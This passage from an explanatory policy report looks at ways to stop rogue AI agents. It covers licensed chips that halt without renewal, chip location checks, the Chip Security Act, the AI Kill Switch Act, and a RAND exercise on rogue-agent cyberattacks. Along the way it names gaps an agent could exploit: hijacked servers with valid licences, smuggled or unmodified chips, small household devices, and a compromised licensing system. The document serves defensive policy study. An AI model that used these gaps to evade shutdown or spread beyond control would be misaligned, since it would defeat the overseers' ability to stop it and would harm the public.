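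Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools, even combined, are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that prevention is therefore essential. The case against the pulse and the global shutdown is convincing. It applies less to measures that several countries prepare together, because the paper considers only what the United States could do alone and quickly. Vermeer expects advance planning to allow better options, including coordinated local and national responses.

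### Chips that stop without a licence

In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed a more selective measure in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Every high-performance data-centre chip would contain a security module, a protected component that can block the rest of the chip from operating. The check would work as follows:

1. The chipmaker or a regulator issues a digital licence for one particular chip, valid for a limited time.
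2. The module checks that the licence is current and that the chip's built-in software is genuine and up to date.
3. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip.
4. The owner has to renew the licence before it expires, and the issuer can decline to renew it.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a similar idea called offline licensing. The chip checks a licence it already holds, so an agent could not avoid the check by disconnecting the chip from the internet.

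Refusing to renew a chip's licence would stop an agent running on it only when the current licence expired. With 30-day licences, a chip could run for up to a month after the issuer decided to stop it. Daily licences would work faster, but a fault at the issuer could halt every licensed data centre within a day.

Much of the technology already exists. iPhones use similar mechanisms to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses them to check that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centres. But most commercial versions are not built to withstand a skilled attacker who has physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to make them secure enough.

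CNAS designed the licence mainly to enforce export controls, and it is less suited to finding a rogue agent. Like an identity check on a cloud customer, it controls who may use the hardware but does not show what the hardware is doing. A hijacked server would normally have a valid licence, so someone would have to identify the chips the agent was using, or the issuer would have to stop renewing licences for many innocent owners.

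### What Congress and chipmakers have done since

Congress has not required such licences, and no company is known to sell AI chips that need one for this purpose. The closest bill, the Chip Security Act, is meant to reveal where exported chips are. It explicitly does not require a kill switch, as the Center for AI Safety points out in *The Chip Security Act*.

A House committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. In November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence act, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The committee's version would give the government up to a year after enactment to require the checks, which could be inspections or electronic signals.

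In an electronic check, a server at a known location contacts the chip and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Dorsey (2026) says in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated this method on Nvidia's H100 chips.

The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a study by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also finds location checks feasible, though they would cost a significant amount and have serious shortcomings.

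Location checks can't stop an agent, but a reliable record of chip locations would make a licence more useful, because to disable one data centre, the issuer has to know which chips are in it.

Attackers could also target any control built into chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposes the Chip Security Act, compares it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read protected messages. A researcher found a major flaw in the chip in 1994. This concern applies more to licences than to location checks, because an attacker who took over the licensing system might be able to shut down other people's data centres.

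### Chips that a licence would miss

A licence works only on chips that have a module to enforce it. CNAS suggests that software updates could add an early version of the module to chips awaiting export. Owners of chips already in use, especially criminals running agents, would have little reason to install an update that lets someone else switch off their hardware.

A law passed now would not add licence checks to chips that have already been smuggled, and those chips could remain useful for years. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

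The proposal also leaves out most small devices. CNAS wants these controls mainly on data-centre chips, with limited controls on consumer graphics chips if the government restricts exports of those too. Phones and television boxes would need no licence, and some models are small enough to run on household devices. Licences would therefore mainly limit agents that need the largest models, and only over many years, as new chips replaced old ones.

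### Who would give the order

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

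An order like that could have ended the Hugging Face intrusion if an official had known about it, but it would not work against copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) advises officials to find where an incident is coming from, choose the least disruptive measure that would stop it, and identify who controls that measure. The options it describes range from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting a whole data centre. Working this out during an emergency could take longer than the shutdown itself, so it would help officials to have the contacts and legal powers ready beforehand. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) warns that it is still unclear who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

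RAND has also run an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to *Infinite Potential*, RAND's report, the participants needed to know who was behind the attack to decide how to deal with other countries. If officials mistook a rogue AI agent for a foreign government's weapon, they might retaliate against a country whose help they needed to switch off the machines it was running on.
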